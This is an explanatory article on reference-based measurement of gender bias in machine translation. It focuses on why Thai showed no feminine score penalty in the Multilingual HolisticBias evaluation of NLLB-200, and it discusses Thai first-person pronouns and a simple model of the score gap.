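# Measuring gender bias in Thai and other languages without grammatical gender: how a generic pronoun changes the score of feminine references

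## How does a feminine reference measure gender bias?

A machine translation system has gender bias if it tends to favour one gender, usually the masculine, or to translate sentences about women less well than the same sentences about men. English often doesn't specify a person's gender. A man or a woman could say "I'm an alcoholic", but a Spanish translator has to choose between *un alcohólico* for a man and *una alcohólica* for a woman. Either can be correct, so a system's bias shows only in how often it chooses the same gender across many sentences.

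A common way to measure gender bias is to score the same output twice, once against human translations in the masculine and once against human translations in the feminine. The best-known multilingual test of this kind uses Multilingual HolisticBias, a set of 325 short English sentences about people, with human translations into other languages. In *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023) found that output scored lower against the feminine translations in every target language they compared except Thai. Whether Thai is a real exception depends on what the two scores measure.

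### References and overlap scores

A reference is a human translation against which a program compares a system's output. The practice goes back to *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), which proposed a cheap substitute for human judges and assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation. BLEU measures closeness by counting n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The precision *p<sub>n</sub>* is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each word of the reference can match only once. If the output is "the" seven times and the reference is "The cat is on the mat", the single-word precision *p<sub>1</sub>* is 2/7, because the reference contains "the" twice.

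Precision alone would reward an output of two or three safe words, so BLEU multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP. With *c* for the length of the output and *r* for the length of the reference, the formula is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

Papineni and colleagues set *N* to 4 and weighted each n-gram length equally, with *w<sub>n</sub>* = 1/4. The score lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply it by 100 and report it in points. Because the formula takes a geometric mean, a single precision of zero makes the whole score zero. This seldom happens over the large test sets BLEU is meant for, but it happens easily in a short sentence. Costa-jussà and colleagues used smoothing, a common remedy that adds a small constant to the counts.

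They also used a variant, spBLEU, that applies the same formula to word pieces instead of words. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) introduced it so that text in many languages could be split the same way. Ordinary BLEU depends on knowing where words end, but Thai, Burmese and Khmer are written without spaces between words. spBLEU splits text in all languages with a single vocabulary of 256,000 pieces, learned from text in those languages.

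The score chrF goes down to the level of characters. It combines precision (chrP, the share of the output's character sequences that occur in the reference) with recall (chrR, the share of the reference's character sequences that occur in the output):

$$\text{chrF}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{chrP}\cdot\text{chrR}}{\beta^2\,\text{chrP}+\text{chrR}}$$

chrF usually averages over sequences of one to six characters, with β = 2 to give recall more weight than precision. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), which describes Meta's speech and text translation model, uses chrF rather than BLEU for the HolisticBias sentences because they average only six words, and BLEU drops quickly when there are few long n-grams to match.

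BLASER turns the source, output and reference into vectors that represent their meaning and scores how similar the vectors are (Chen, Duquenne and colleagues, 2022).

### Grammatical gender, gendered pronouns and gendered nouns

Two references can differ in gender only if the target language has some way of showing it, and languages differ in where they do so. Grammatical gender is a system of noun classes with which other words must agree. The linguist Greville Corbett treats agreement as the defining criterion in "Number of Genders", a chapter of the *World Atlas of Language Structures*. Russian has grammatical gender because the verb "lay" is *ležal* when its subject is the noun for "magazine" and *ležala* when its subject is the noun for "book". A language does not have grammatical gender merely because it has separate nouns for "uncle" and "sister", or because men and women choose different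 words when they speak. Somewhat over half of the 256 languages in Corbett's sample have no grammatical gender by this definition.

| | Agreement with the noun | Pronouns for a third person | Nouns for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | *un alcohólico*, *una alcohólica* | *él*, *ella* | *padre*, *madre* |
| English | none on articles, adjectives or verbs | "he", "she" | "father", "mother" |
| Finnish | none | *hän* for anyone | *isä*, *äiti* |

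Corbett counts the choice between "he" and "she" as agreement, so he classifies English as a gender language, of a rare type in which pronouns are the only evidence of gender. For translation, English still differs greatly from Spanish, because most first-person English sentences contain no word that could agree with the speaker's gender.

A genderless language has no grammatical gender, though it may have nouns or pronouns that only men or only women use. *Translate With Care* (2025), a study of translation by large language models, uses "genderless" more narrowly, for languages whose pronouns also carry no gender, such as Finnish (*hän*) and Turkish (*o*). Thai is genderless only in the wider sense, because it has a word for "I" that only men use.

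A language can have separate masculine and feminine references only if its translations can show the person's gender. In Finnish, men and women both say *Olen alkoholisti* for "I'm an alcoholic". For Finnish, Turkish and thirteen other languages, the translators of Multilingual HolisticBias produced only generic references, which don't show whether the person is a man or a woman. Costa-jussà and colleagues left these languages out of the comparison, along with nine others that had fewer than a hundred masculine translations.

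### From English: does the system overgeneralize?

In the more common of the two standard tests, the source is English and states no gender. The system translates each sentence once. A program then scores that one output against the masculine references and again against the feminine references, and the difference is the masculine–feminine gap:

gap = score against masculine references − score against feminine references

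A positive gap means that the output is closer to the masculine set. Because the source doesn't specify a gender, researchers interpret a positive gap as overgeneralization, a tendency to choose one gender in such cases.

Costa-jussà and colleagues print an example from NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages that Meta released in 2022. The English sentence is "I'm an alcoholic" and the model's output is *Soy un alcohólico*. The masculine reference is *Yo soy un alcohólico*, the feminine one *Yo soy una alcohólica*. A simple count, without capitals and full stops, goes like this:

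| | Masculine reference | Feminine reference |
|---|---|---|
| Output words that match | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 (*soy*) |
| Output word pairs that match | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Brevity penalty (3 words against 4) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Score from single words only, × 100 | 72 | 24 |

The gap is 48 points. Both references begin with *Yo* ("I"), which Spanish speakers often drop, and the penalty for omitting it from the output is the same in both columns. If matching is case-sensitive, *Soy* no longer matches *soy*, and the matches fall to two of three and none of three. In both versions, the columns differ because of *un* versus *una* and the last letter of the noun.

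A mismatch in that last letter lowers chrF, a character-based score, much less than it lowers spBLEU. With spaces removed, the output contains 13 three-letter sequences, of which all 13 occur in the masculine reference and 11 in the feminine one. Because the same gender choice produces gaps of quite different sizes in spBLEU and chrF, points in one should not be compared with points in the other.

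A single sentence proves little because, as Costa-jussà and colleagues note, the masculine here could come from a general default or from a stereotype about who drinks. Over the whole set, a system with no preference should match the feminine references about as often as the masculine ones. But NLLB-200 scored on average 7.9 spBLEU points lower against the feminine references than against the masculine ones. The largest gap was in Spanish, at 23.0 points.

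The gap can also miss gender choices that cancel each other out. NLLB-200 translated "I have friends who are homemakers" as *Tengo amigos que son amas de casa*, with a masculine word for "friends" and a feminine word for "homemakers". Six of its seven words match the masculine reference (*amigos*, *amos de casa*) and six match the feminine one (*amigas*, *amas de casa*). The gap in single-word matches is therefore zero, even though the output combines a masculine default with a stereotype about housework.

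### Into English: is the system robust?

The other standard test goes in the opposite direction, into English. The human translations become the source, the system translates the masculine and feminine versions of each sentence, and a program scores both outputs against the same English reference. This measures gender robustness, or how little the quality changes when only the gender in the source changes. SeamlessM4T illustrates both tests with the sentence "I'm a homemaker". Translating it into Spanish tests whether the system writes *amo de casa* or *ama de casa*, and translating both Spanish versions into English tests whether the results are equally good.

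With NLLB-200, neither did. NLLB-200 translated *Soy amo de casa* as "I'm the master of the house" and *Soy ama de casa* as "I'm a housewife". The feminine version shares more words with the reference, so this example counts in favour of feminine sources. On average, though, masculine sources scored 3.8 spBLEU points higher.

Costa-jussà and colleagues' two averages suggest that the problem is larger when translating out of English than into it, and the results for the speech model in SeamlessM4T follow the same pattern. When it translated spoken English into text in other languages, it averaged 49.9 chrF against masculine references and 45.0 against feminine ones, a relative difference of 10.9%. Into English, it averaged 54.3 for masculine sources and 52.4 for feminine ones, a difference of 3.7%. This is expected, because a system translating into English can often drop the gender, while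 one translating into Spanish usually has to supply it.

### The assumption behind the gap

Bias tests don't need references. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) gave six systems English sentences that reveal a person's gender, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". Their program found the Spanish word for "doctor" in the output and identified its gender from its form, *el doctor* or *la doctora*. In 2019, Google Translate got the gender right in 53.1% of the Spanish cases. The method directly shows which gender a system chose, but it works only in languages whose word forms show gender, and all eight target languages had grammatical gender.

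Scoring against references needs no grammatical analysis of the output, which makes it easy to extend to dozens of languages. However, the program only counts the overlap between the output and each set of references, so gender enters the score only through the labels on the two sets. To read the gap between the two scores as bias, one must therefore assume that the masculine references show that the person is a man, that the feminine references show that she is a woman, and that the two sets differ in no other way.

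Where this holds, the gap follows the gender of the output. *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) checks this with translations by LLaMA, a language model from Meta, scored by a learned metric instead of word counts. Masculine Catalan translations scored 0.85 against masculine references and 0.79 against feminine ones. When the model had to produce feminine translations, the scores were 0.77 and 0.82 respectively, so the gap changed sign. In German, the same switch barely changed the scores, which went from 0.54 and 0.53 to 0.52 and 0.52.

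Even Spanish does not fully meet the assumption. *Amigos* can mean male friends or a mixed group, so a "masculine" reference with *amigos* may just be the ordinary translation of "friends". Costa-jussà and colleagues raise this possibility, and their averages across languages give it some support. The gap was 7.4 spBLEU points (35.7 against 28.3) for sentences like "I have friends who are …", but only 0.8 (29.3 against 28.5) for "I'm …". Some of the apparent preference for men may therefore be a preference for the mixed plural, though sentences about friends also have more gendered words that can fail to match the reference.

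A feminine set can break the assumption more thoroughly. If its reference for a sentence is identical to the masculine one, the gap for that sentence is zero whatever the system writes. If it contains a generic form where the masculine set has a male one, the program compares male wording with generic wording, and a system that tends to use the generic form will score higher on the "feminine" side without writing any feminine words. The risk is greatest in genderless languages, where no article or adjective agrees with the speaker and "I" may be the only word in the sentence that can show gender.

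## Does Thai have a feminine word for "I"?

Thai has a women's word for "I", *dichan*. Costa-jussà and colleagues overlook it when they suggest a reason for their unusual Thai result, writing that Thai has a generic first-person pronoun and a male one "but no female-specific form". In *The Emergence of Male and Female Personal Pronouns in the Thai Language*, Jiaphong (2025) counts three female forms, of which *dichan* is the standard one today. But *dichan* is formal and women rarely use it in casual writing, so a translator could have good reasons to avoid it.

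### How a Thai speaker's gender shows

A Thai speaker's gender shows mainly in the word for "I". Attaviriyanupap notes in *Wie 'Haar' zu 'Maus' wird* ("How 'hair' becomes 'mouse'") that the choice depends on the speaker's gender identity as well as sex. *Phom*, the usual "I" for men, also means "hair", and *nu*, which a woman may call herself when talking to someone older, also means "mouse".

Gender is only one of the things a speaker has to consider. *Self-reference in Japanese and Thai*, a comparative study, adds age, kinship, occupation, formality and even whether someone else is listening. Saisuwan (2011), in *Kathoeys’ and women’s use of first-person personal reference terms in Thai*, sorts the common pronouns by gender and formality roughly as follows:

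| Word for "I" | Who uses it | Register |
|---|---|---|
| *phom* | men | polite, suits most situations |
| *kraphom* | men | more formal than *phom* |
| *dichan* | women | formal, more so than *phom* |
| *khaphachao* | anyone | very formal, mostly in writing |
| *nu* | women, to someone older or of higher rank | middle |
| *chan* | anyone | middle |
| *rao* | anyone; also means "we" | middle |
| *khao* | women, with people they are close to | informal |
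| *ku* | anyone | very informal, impolite |

A man can use the male pronoun *phom* with a colleague, a shopkeeper or a judge. The table has no female equivalent. A woman who wants a female pronoun has to choose between the formal *dichan*, the humble *nu* and the intimate *khao*.

Not everyone describes *chan* as neutral. Learn Thai in Singapore's *The many different ways to say "I" in Thai Language*, a language school's guide, teaches it as the default "I" for women but says men can use it too. Jiaphong treats *chan* as neutral in origin but also summarises Somchai Samniengngam's 2009 study of monologues, in which only women and kathoeys (male-to-female transgender people) used it. These descriptions are compatible because anyone may say *chan*, but men usually have *phom* available, so women probably say *chan* more often than men do.

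Speakers can also refer to themselves without a pronoun. Many use their nickname, and doctors and teachers use their job title (*mo*, *khru*). Others use a kinship term, even with people who are not relatives. Some kinship terms show gender, such as *pa* ("aunt"), but *phi* means an older brother or sister. One woman in Saisuwan's data put *phi* before her own name and called herself *phi Wasan*.

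Thai speakers often leave out the subject, including "I", when the listener can work out who it is. A man can say either *phom pai* ("I'm going") or just *pai*. Saisuwan notes that leaving it out also spares the speaker from having to find the right pronoun. In Samniengngam's monologues, all four gender groups omitted "I" more often than they used any one word for it.

Even then, the end of the sentence may show the speaker's gender. Thai speakers make a sentence polite by adding a short word, or particle, which is *khrap* for men and *kha* for women. A man would say "I'm going" as *pai khrap*, and a woman would say *pai kha*. Pronouns and particles usually agree. When people in Saisuwan's data called themselves *phom* and used a polite particle, it was always *khrap*.

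Third-person pronouns show less about gender. Sublearn, a language-learning site, lists *khao* for both "he" and "she" (the informal "I" in the table has the same spelling). According to the official dictionary, *lon* can refer to either sex, but Jiaphong observes that speakers now seldom use it for men and expects it to become a female pronoun. Third-person pronouns hardly matter for the translation test, because none of the three sentence patterns in Multilingual HolisticBias contains "he" or "she". The patterns begin "I'm", "I have friends who are" and "What do you think about".

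### How *phom* and *dichan* acquired a gender

The gendered pronouns are fairly recent. Jiaphong looked for them in documents from five periods, ranging from the stone inscriptions of the Sukhothai kingdom, which began in the 13th century, to present-day novels. None appeared before the Bangkok period, which began in 1782. After that, Jiaphong found four male forms (*phom*, *kraphom*, *klao-phom* and *klao-kraphom*) and three female ones (*dichan*, *dian* and *ichan*).

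*Phom* was only a noun meaning "hair" until the reign of Rama IV (1851–1868), when men began to use it for "I". Jiaphong connects its politeness with the high position of hair on the body. Men could show more respect by adding the syllable *kra-*, and even more by adding *klao*, a word for the head. The female *ichan* combines the neutral *chan* with a feminine prefix, while *dian* is a shortened form of *dichan*.

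*Dichan* began as a polite pronoun used by both sexes. Jiaphong quotes a nobleman who used it with another official in the time of Rama III, and Rama IV used it when addressing monks. Later only women used it, but the paper gives two dates for the change. One passage of the abstract places it between the reigns of Rama VII and Rama VIII, who became king in 1935. Another places it in the reign of Rama IV, at least 67 years earlier. The body of the paper repeats the contradiction.

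The king's own usage shows that *dichan* was not yet exclusively female in his reign, so the earlier date can at most mark the beginning of the change. The quotations are consistent with a gradual shift, but dating it would require counts of male and female uses by period, which Jiaphong does not provide. The dictionary that Saisuwan cites still records a male *dichan*, though not in everyday conversation. The exact date makes no difference for a dataset from 2023, since *dichan* had been a women's pronoun for generations by either account.

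Jiaphong suggests two causes for the new gendered forms: contact with European languages such as English and French, and Western ideas about the position of women. The main evidence is that the forms appeared when contact with the West was growing, which suggests a link but doesn't show that one caused the other. Jiaphong stresses that these pronouns have gender only in their meaning, so Thai remains a genderless language.

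The documents also show that marking gender in Thai is tied to politeness. Speakers used the gendered pronouns with superiors and equals, but never with inferiors, to whom they used neutral words instead. In one of Jiaphong's examples, from a novel, a daughter asks *Khun mae hai ha dichan rue kha* ("Did you send for me, Mother?"). Both *dichan* and *kha* show that the speaker is female, and she uses both out of respect for her mother.

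### What women call themselves in practice

Saisuwan counted the words for "I" in 250 discussion threads on Thai websites in 2011. 150 of the threads came from two forums about make-up and beauty, where most members were presumably women, and 100 came from a forum for kathoeys.

| Pronoun | Women's forums | Kathoey forum |
|---|---|---|
| *rao* (neutral) | 1,374 | 883 |
| other neutral pronouns | 27 | 29 |
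| *dichan* (female) | 4 | 140 |
| *nu* (female) | 30 | 152 |
| other female pronouns | 11 | 37 |
| *phom* (male) | 25 | 27 |
| Total | 1,471 | 1,268 |

Neutral pronouns were the most common on both the women's forums (95%) and the kathoey forum (72%). Female pronouns made up 3% on the women's forums and 26% on the kathoey forum. Saisuwan argues that kathoeys use female pronouns to present themselves as women, and so use them more than other women do. *Kathoey’s reinterpretation of Thai feminine pronouns and the construction of gender identity*, a summary of Saisuwan's later work by a linguistics centre at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, gives nearly the same shares.

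*Dichan* appears only four times on the women's forums. In one example, a woman refers to herself as *rao* while describing her skin problems, then switches to *dichan* to say that she has tried every remedy. Saisuwan reads such switches as emphasis. For kathoeys, by contrast, *dichan* was an ordinary way of saying "I".

Saisuwan inferred the writers' gender from the topic of each forum, and the 25 uses of *phom* suggest that some men took part in the women's forums. More importantly, one would expect few formal pronouns in a chat about make-up, so the counts don't measure how often women use *dichan* in a speech, a job interview or a business letter.

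A questionnaire in the same study provides indirect evidence. Saisuwan asked 17 kathoeys and 19 women, recruited through friends, about several of the words. Both groups described *dichan* as female, polite and formal, and said they used it to keep some distance from the other person. Most of the kathoeys said they used *phom* in formal situations. The sample is small, but the answers are consistent with the grammars.

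An older study seems to contradict the forum data. For *Sex differentiation in the use of first person personal pronouns*, Kongtrakool (1996) surveyed 433 arts students at Chulalongkorn University: 392 women, 25 men and 16 people whom the thesis calls "effeminate males". The women mostly used female pronouns and particles. Both women and men used more neutral forms with parents and close friends than with teachers and people they knew less well.

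Saisuwan attributes the difference to the setting, since students answering questions about teachers and parents are likely to follow convention more than people on a forum. But the two studies also classify *rao* differently, with Kongtrakool counting it as female and Saisuwan as neutral. If Saisuwan had also counted *rao* as female, the share of female pronouns on the women's forums would have been 96% instead of 3%.

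Speakers of all four gender groups used *rao* in Samniengngam's monologues, which supports Saisuwan's classification. If *rao* is neutral, women in informal settings overwhelmingly use a word for "I" that does not show their gender. If *rao* is instead female, the claim that Thai has no female "I" is even less accurate, because the word is very common.

### Is the "no female-specific form" statement wrong?

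Thai vocabulary does include a feminine word for "I", *dichan*, which linguists have long paired with the masculine *phom*. Attaviriyanupap (2015), in *The linguistic representation of gender in Thai*, cites a 1992 article by Yuphaphann Hunchamlong whose title calls them "male and female first-person pronouns in Thai". Costa-jussà and colleagues also write that women use only the generic pronoun, which the forum data contradict. Thai has several generic pronouns, including *rao*, *chan* and *khaphachao*, which differ in register.

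But Costa-jussà and colleagues conclude only that the generic pronoun is probably much more frequent than the male one. The forum counts support the view that generic forms dominate in women's informal writing. They don't show how often men choose *rao* or *chan* over *phom*, which we would need to know to compare the pronouns across all speakers.

The instructions to the translators help explain the absence of *dichan*. They asked for wording generic enough to fit most contexts, and for separate versions in languages with noun classes or grammatical gender, which Thai lacks. A sentence such as "I'm an alcoholic" comes with no indication of who is speaking to whom. *Phom* suits a man in most polite situations, while *dichan* sounds like a woman speaking formally. A translator who wanted a natural sentence for a woman might well have preferred *chan* or *rao*.

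A small study of interpreting shows that a neutral form can work even in front of an audience. In *Effects of different first-person pronouns and politeness sentence-ending particles* (Laojariyakun, 2017), a female interpreter translated three cooking demonstrations from English into Thai using different words for "I". The audience much preferred the neutral job title *chef* to *phom*, which clashed with the interpreter's gender, and to the very formal *khaphachao*. We cannot tell from this comparison whether listeners would also have preferred *chef* to *dichan*.

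These are good reasons for choosing a generic pronoun, but they don't make the result a feminine reference. *Chan* in a translation doesn't show that the speaker is a woman, even if women are more likely to use it. The instructions also don't explain why the dataset contains 238 masculine Thai translations and no feminine ones, when Thai has no grammatical gender for men either.

### What a Thai feminine reference could have contained

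Thai offers several ways to write a feminine version of "I'm an alcoholic". The following translations are illustrations and do not come from the dataset:

| Thai | What it shows about the speaker |
|---|---|
| *Phom pen khon tit lao* | a man |
| *Dichan pen khon tit lao* | a woman, speaking formally |
| *Chan pen khon tit lao kha* | a woman, speaking politely |
| *Chan pen khon tit lao khrap* | a man, speaking politely |
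| *Chan pen khon tit lao* | not stated |
| *Pen khon tit lao* | not stated |

*Dichan* is more formal than *phom*, so if the two were paired, a system could match the masculine reference more often because it tends to produce everyday language, without any bias toward men. The pair would otherwise have been the simplest solution, because the two sentences would differ in a single word, much as *un alcohólico* and *una alcohólica* differ only in their endings.

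The particles avoid this problem. *Khrap* and *kha* are equally polite, so if both references use *chan*, only the speaker's gender changes. But both versions are then more polite than the English, which has no equivalent particle. Men also use *chan* with *khrap* less often than *phom* with *khrap*. Translators could instead have combined the two markers, with *phom* and *khrap* in one set and *dichan* and *kha* in the other, but the feminine set would then have been more formal.

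None of these options works as well for the other sentence patterns. In "I have friends who are homemakers", *phom* and *dichan* show the speaker's gender, whereas the Spanish *amigos* and *amigas* show the friends' gender. The Thai word for "friend", *phuean*, has no gender, so a translator who wanted to show that the friends are women would have to add the word for "woman", *phuying*, which the English doesn't contain. "What do you think about disabled children?" has no "I" to translate. A final *khrap* or *kha* could still show the gender of the person asking, but not that of the children.

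## Why did Thai score no worse against feminine references?

Thai scored no worse because its "feminine" references are generic translations, which don't show the speaker's gender. Multilingual HolisticBias contains 238 masculine Thai translations and no feminine ones, and Costa-jussà and colleagues filled the gaps with generic ones. The two Thai scores therefore show how closely the model's output matches men's wording and generic wording. The generic wording probably scored slightly higher because the model wrote a generic pronoun more often than the male *phom*, but Costa-jussà and colleagues published no count of the pronouns in its output.

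### The 325 sentences

Multilingual HolisticBias takes its sentences from HolisticBias, an English dataset of more than 472,000 sentences. Most combine one of 26 sentence patterns with one of about 600 descriptions of people ("deaf", "Mormon", "curly-haired") and one of 30 nouns. Combining parts this way doesn't work in languages where a description changes the words around it, so Costa-jussà and colleagues selected a few hundred complete sentences and had professionals translate them.

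They chose only 29 of their 118 descriptions at random. The other 89 had already led NLLB-200, the model they went on to test, to produce either the most toxic translations (44) or unreliable ones (45). The sentences are therefore probably harder for NLLB-200 than a random selection would have been, and its scores on them are a poor guide to how well it translates in general.

Each description appears in two or three patterns, because some don't make sense with "children". Costa-jussà and colleagues don't report how many of the 325 sentences use each pattern, but we can work it out from the number of measurements behind their averages. "Refugee", which fits all three patterns, has 450 measurements, and "nonagenarian", which doesn't fit "children", has 300, so each sentence accounts for 150.

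| Pattern | Measurements | Sentences | Contains "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have friends who are …" | 17,700 | 118 | yes |
| "I'm …" | 17,700 | 118 | yes |
| "What do you think about … children?" | 13,338 | about 89 | no |

About 236 of the 325 sentences contain "I". In Thai, these are the sentences in which a pronoun can show that the speaker is a man.

The translators worked in 50 languages and produced 20,459 sentences. The researchers sorted these into masculine, feminine, neutral and generic sets, but don't explain how "neutral" differs from "generic". Two reviewers from other translation companies then checked each translation, and the reviewed version became the final one.

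Costa-jussà and colleagues write that they excluded nine languages besides the fifteen with only generic translations, but they list ten, from Assamese to Welsh. Ten must be right, because it leaves 25 target languages, and adding English gives the 26 languages they mention.

### The scores from English

Costa-jussà and colleagues scored NLLB-200's output against the masculine references alone, the feminine references alone, and both together. In the combined score, a run of words counts as a match if it occurs in either reference.

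After Spanish, the largest gaps were in Slovak (17.6 spBLEU points) and Catalan (16.5), against an average of 7.9. Thai was the one exception. Costa-jussà and colleagues show its scores for translation from English in a bar chart without figures, but in a preprint of May 2023 they describe the feminine score as "only slightly better".

Adding the feminine references to the masculine ones raised the average score by only 0.4 points. If NLLB-200 had often written feminine forms, the feminine references would have matched many words that the masculine ones missed, and the gain would have been much larger. Across the 25 languages, then, the model clearly preferred masculine wording. The lack of a gap in Thai doesn't show that the model had no such preference there, because the Thai test used different material.

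### The fallback rule

Few sentences have separate masculine and feminine translations in every language. For example, "What do you think about deaf children?" may need only one translation in a language where the words for "deaf" and "children" have the same form for boys and girls. Scoring only the sentences with two translations would have meant testing each language on a different set of sentences.

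Costa-jussà and colleagues solved this with a fallback rule. If a sentence has no masculine translation, they put its neutral translation in the masculine set, or its generic translation if it has no neutral one either. They fill the feminine set the same way, so every language has 325 references in each set.

| Target language | Masculine translations | Feminine translations | Places to fill in the masculine set | Places to fill in the feminine set |
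|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 225 | 229 | 100 | 96 |
| Russian | 106 | 106 | 219 | 219 |
| Marathi | 128 | 128 | 197 | 197 |
| Arabic | 325 | 168 | 0 | 157 |
| Thai | 238 | 0 | 87 | 325 |

The rule does little harm when the sentences that lack a masculine version also lack a feminine one. Russian has 106 masculine and 106 feminine translations. If these belong to the same sentences, the other 219 sentences have identical references in both sets, so they can't favour either gender and only make the gap smaller than it would be on the 106 sentences alone.

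In Thai, the rule changes what the test compares. The feminine set consists entirely of substitutes, so no Thai sentence in the test contains a word that identifies the speaker as a woman. For 87 sentences, the masculine set also contains a substitute, and those sentences don't affect the gap. For the other 238, a program compares the output with a sentence that only a man would say and then with one that anyone could say.

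Costa-jussà and colleagues knew this, and they state in a note to their results that Thai has no feminine translations because it uses a generic pronoun instead. They left Thai out of another experiment for this reason. In that experiment, they used LASER and LaBSE, two programs that represent the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, to test whether the masculine or the feminine translation was closer to the English original. They used only real pairs, without substitutes. With LASER, the masculine translations were significantly closer in 18 of the 24 remaining languages.

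The same condition would have excluded Thai from the translation test, but the chart shows Thai beside Spanish and Slovak under the label "feminine reference".

### The explanation in the original study

Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest only that the Thai pronouns, of which the generic one is probably the more frequent, "may have some bearing on this result". They don't explain how, but a model trained on Thai text will tend to write the more frequent pronoun, which is the one in the "feminine" references.

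Later, when they discuss translation between languages other than English, they say more directly that the feminine cases in Thai are scored against the generic sentence, and that the model does better in this condition.

Their explanation doesn't depend on the mistaken claim that Thai has no female "I". Thai has *dichan*, but that doesn't affect the scores if the translators didn't use it. The explanation also requires that the masculine and "feminine" references differ mainly in the pronoun, and that NLLB-200 wrote the generic pronoun more often than *phom*.

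The counts support the first explanation. About 236 English sentences contain "I", and 238 have a masculine Thai translation. If the translators had shown gender mainly through nouns or polite particles, we wouldn't expect the two numbers to be so close, since a particle can end a sentence without "I", such as a question about children, as easily as one with it, such as "I'm an alcoholic". The difference of two is unexplained, but a couple of the questions may have a masculine version, or a couple of sentences may have two.

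It is less clear which generic pronoun the translators chose. Costa-jussà and colleagues print no Thai sentences and mention only a "generic (or underspecified) pronoun", which could be any of several words. The choice matters because an output with *rao* doesn't match a reference with *chan*, although both are generic. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger successor dataset, but it doesn't settle the question because its first eight languages do not include Thai.

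Thai texts offer only indirect evidence for the second condition. Universal Dependencies, a project that labels the grammar of texts in many languages, has a small Thai collection of roughly 20,000 words. Its *Treebank Statistics* lists at least 30 uses of *chan* and 17 of *phom* in that collection. The 103 first-person pronouns recorded there also include *rao* and *khaphachao*, but not *dichan*. This agrees with the guess that generic forms are more frequent, though *rao* often means "we", so not every use of it can be counted as a generic "I".

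Pronoun use differs in other kinds of text. *First Person Pronouns in Thai Political Language* (Nusartlert, 2015) found that politicians used *phom* and *rao* (in the sense of "we") most. A model trained largely on political speeches might therefore prefer *phom* for "I", and the same references could produce a positive gap. The score depends on which pronoun NLLB-200 wrote in these particular sentences, which general word counts can only suggest.

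### A simplified model of the gap

A simple formula shows how the pronouns could produce the Thai result. It is not part of the original study. Suppose that the two references for a sentence differ only in the word for "I", with *phom* in the masculine reference and *chan* in the "feminine" one. Let

- *s* be the share of sentences with a male form, which is 238/325 or 0.73,
- *d* be the number of points an output loses, on average, if its pronoun doesn't match the reference,
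- *a* be the share of these sentences in which the system writes *phom*,
- *b* be the share in which it writes *chan*.

Let *S* be the score the output would get if every pronoun matched. Against the masculine references, the system loses points whenever it doesn't write *phom*. Against the "feminine" ones, it loses points whenever it doesn't write *chan*:

$$\text{masculine score} = S - s\,d\,(1-a), \qquad \text{feminine score} = S - s\,d\,(1-b)$$

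Subtracting the second from the first gives the masculine–feminine gap:

$$\text{gap} = s\,d\,(a-b)$$

The quality of the rest of the translation, *S*, cancels out, so the sign of the gap depends only on whether the system writes *phom* or *chan* more often.

Take some invented numbers. A wrong pronoun costs 15 points, and the system writes *phom* in 30% of the sentences and *chan* in 50%. The gap is then

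$$\frac{238}{325}\times 15\times(0.3-0.5) = -2.2$$

The output scores 2.2 points higher against the "feminine" set. If the system writes *phom* in 50% of the sentences and *chan* in 30%, the gap is +2.2. The remaining 20% of the output, which has another pronoun or none, loses the same number of points against both sets of references.

An output with *dichan* also belongs to this remaining group, because it matches neither reference. The following table gives the gap for systems that always make the same choice, again with 15 points for a wrong pronoun:

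| What the system always writes for "I" | Masculine reference (*phom*) | "Feminine" reference (*chan*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *phom* | match | no match | +11.0 |
| *chan* | no match | match | −11.0 |
| *dichan* | no match | no match | 0 |
| *rao* | no match | no match | 0 |
| nothing | no match | no match | 0 |

Is a loss of 15 points realistic? For a translation that is otherwise perfect, the loss follows from the BLEU formula. "I" comes at the beginning of the Thai sentence, so a wrong pronoun spoils exactly one n-gram of each length. In a sentence of *n* pieces, the four precisions are then (*n*−1)/*n*, (*n*−2)/(*n*−1), (*n*−3)/(*n*−2) and (*n*−4)/(*n*−3). Most of these terms cancel when multiplied, and the score becomes

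$$100\times\left(\frac{n-4}{n}\right)^{1/4}$$

The score falls from 100 to 67 for a sentence of five pieces, such as *phom pen khon tit lao* if each word counts as one piece. It falls to 84 with eight pieces and to 90 with twelve. Smoothing reduces the loss, for example to 25 points with five pieces. Real translations also contain other errors, so they usually have fewer points to lose. A figure of 15 is therefore possible but may be too high. A lower figure would shrink the gap without changing its sign.

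The formula for the gap ignores that a wrong pronoun lowers the score more in some sentences than in others, and that spBLEU over a whole test set is not a plain average of sentence scores. The translators may also have changed other words along with the pronoun. If they wrote the generic versions in a style closer to NLLB-200's, the "feminine" score would rise for a reason unrelated to *phom* or *chan*.

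Scores against both references together would allow a better test, because an output would then lose points only if it contained neither *phom* nor *chan*. According to the model, this score should be higher than the masculine score by *s d b*, and higher than the "feminine" score by *s d a*. With the invented numbers, these gains are 5.5 and 3.3 points. Their ratio equals *b*/*a*, so one could estimate how much more often the system writes *chan* than *phom* without knowing how many points a wrong pronoun loses. Costa-jussà and colleagues plotted all three scores for Thai but didn't print the values. Counting the pronouns in the 238 translations would be even simpler.

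### Marathi and Czech

The figures for translation between all 26 languages provide a check on the explanation. They measure something slightly different from the English test. For most language pairs, the source itself comes in a masculine and a feminine version. Costa-jussà and colleagues translated the masculine source and scored it against the masculine reference, then translated the feminine source and scored it against the feminine reference. The difference between these two scores, averaged over all source languages, is as follows for some of the targets:

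| Target language | Feminine translations | Average difference (spBLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 128 | −1.3 |
| Thai | 0 | −0.5 |
| Czech | 179 | 0.1 |
| Romanian | 183 | 0.1 |
| Belarusian | 134 | 0.5 |
| Tamil | 161 | 0.5 |
| Spanish | 229 | 5.5 |
| Lithuanian | 165 | 10.7 |

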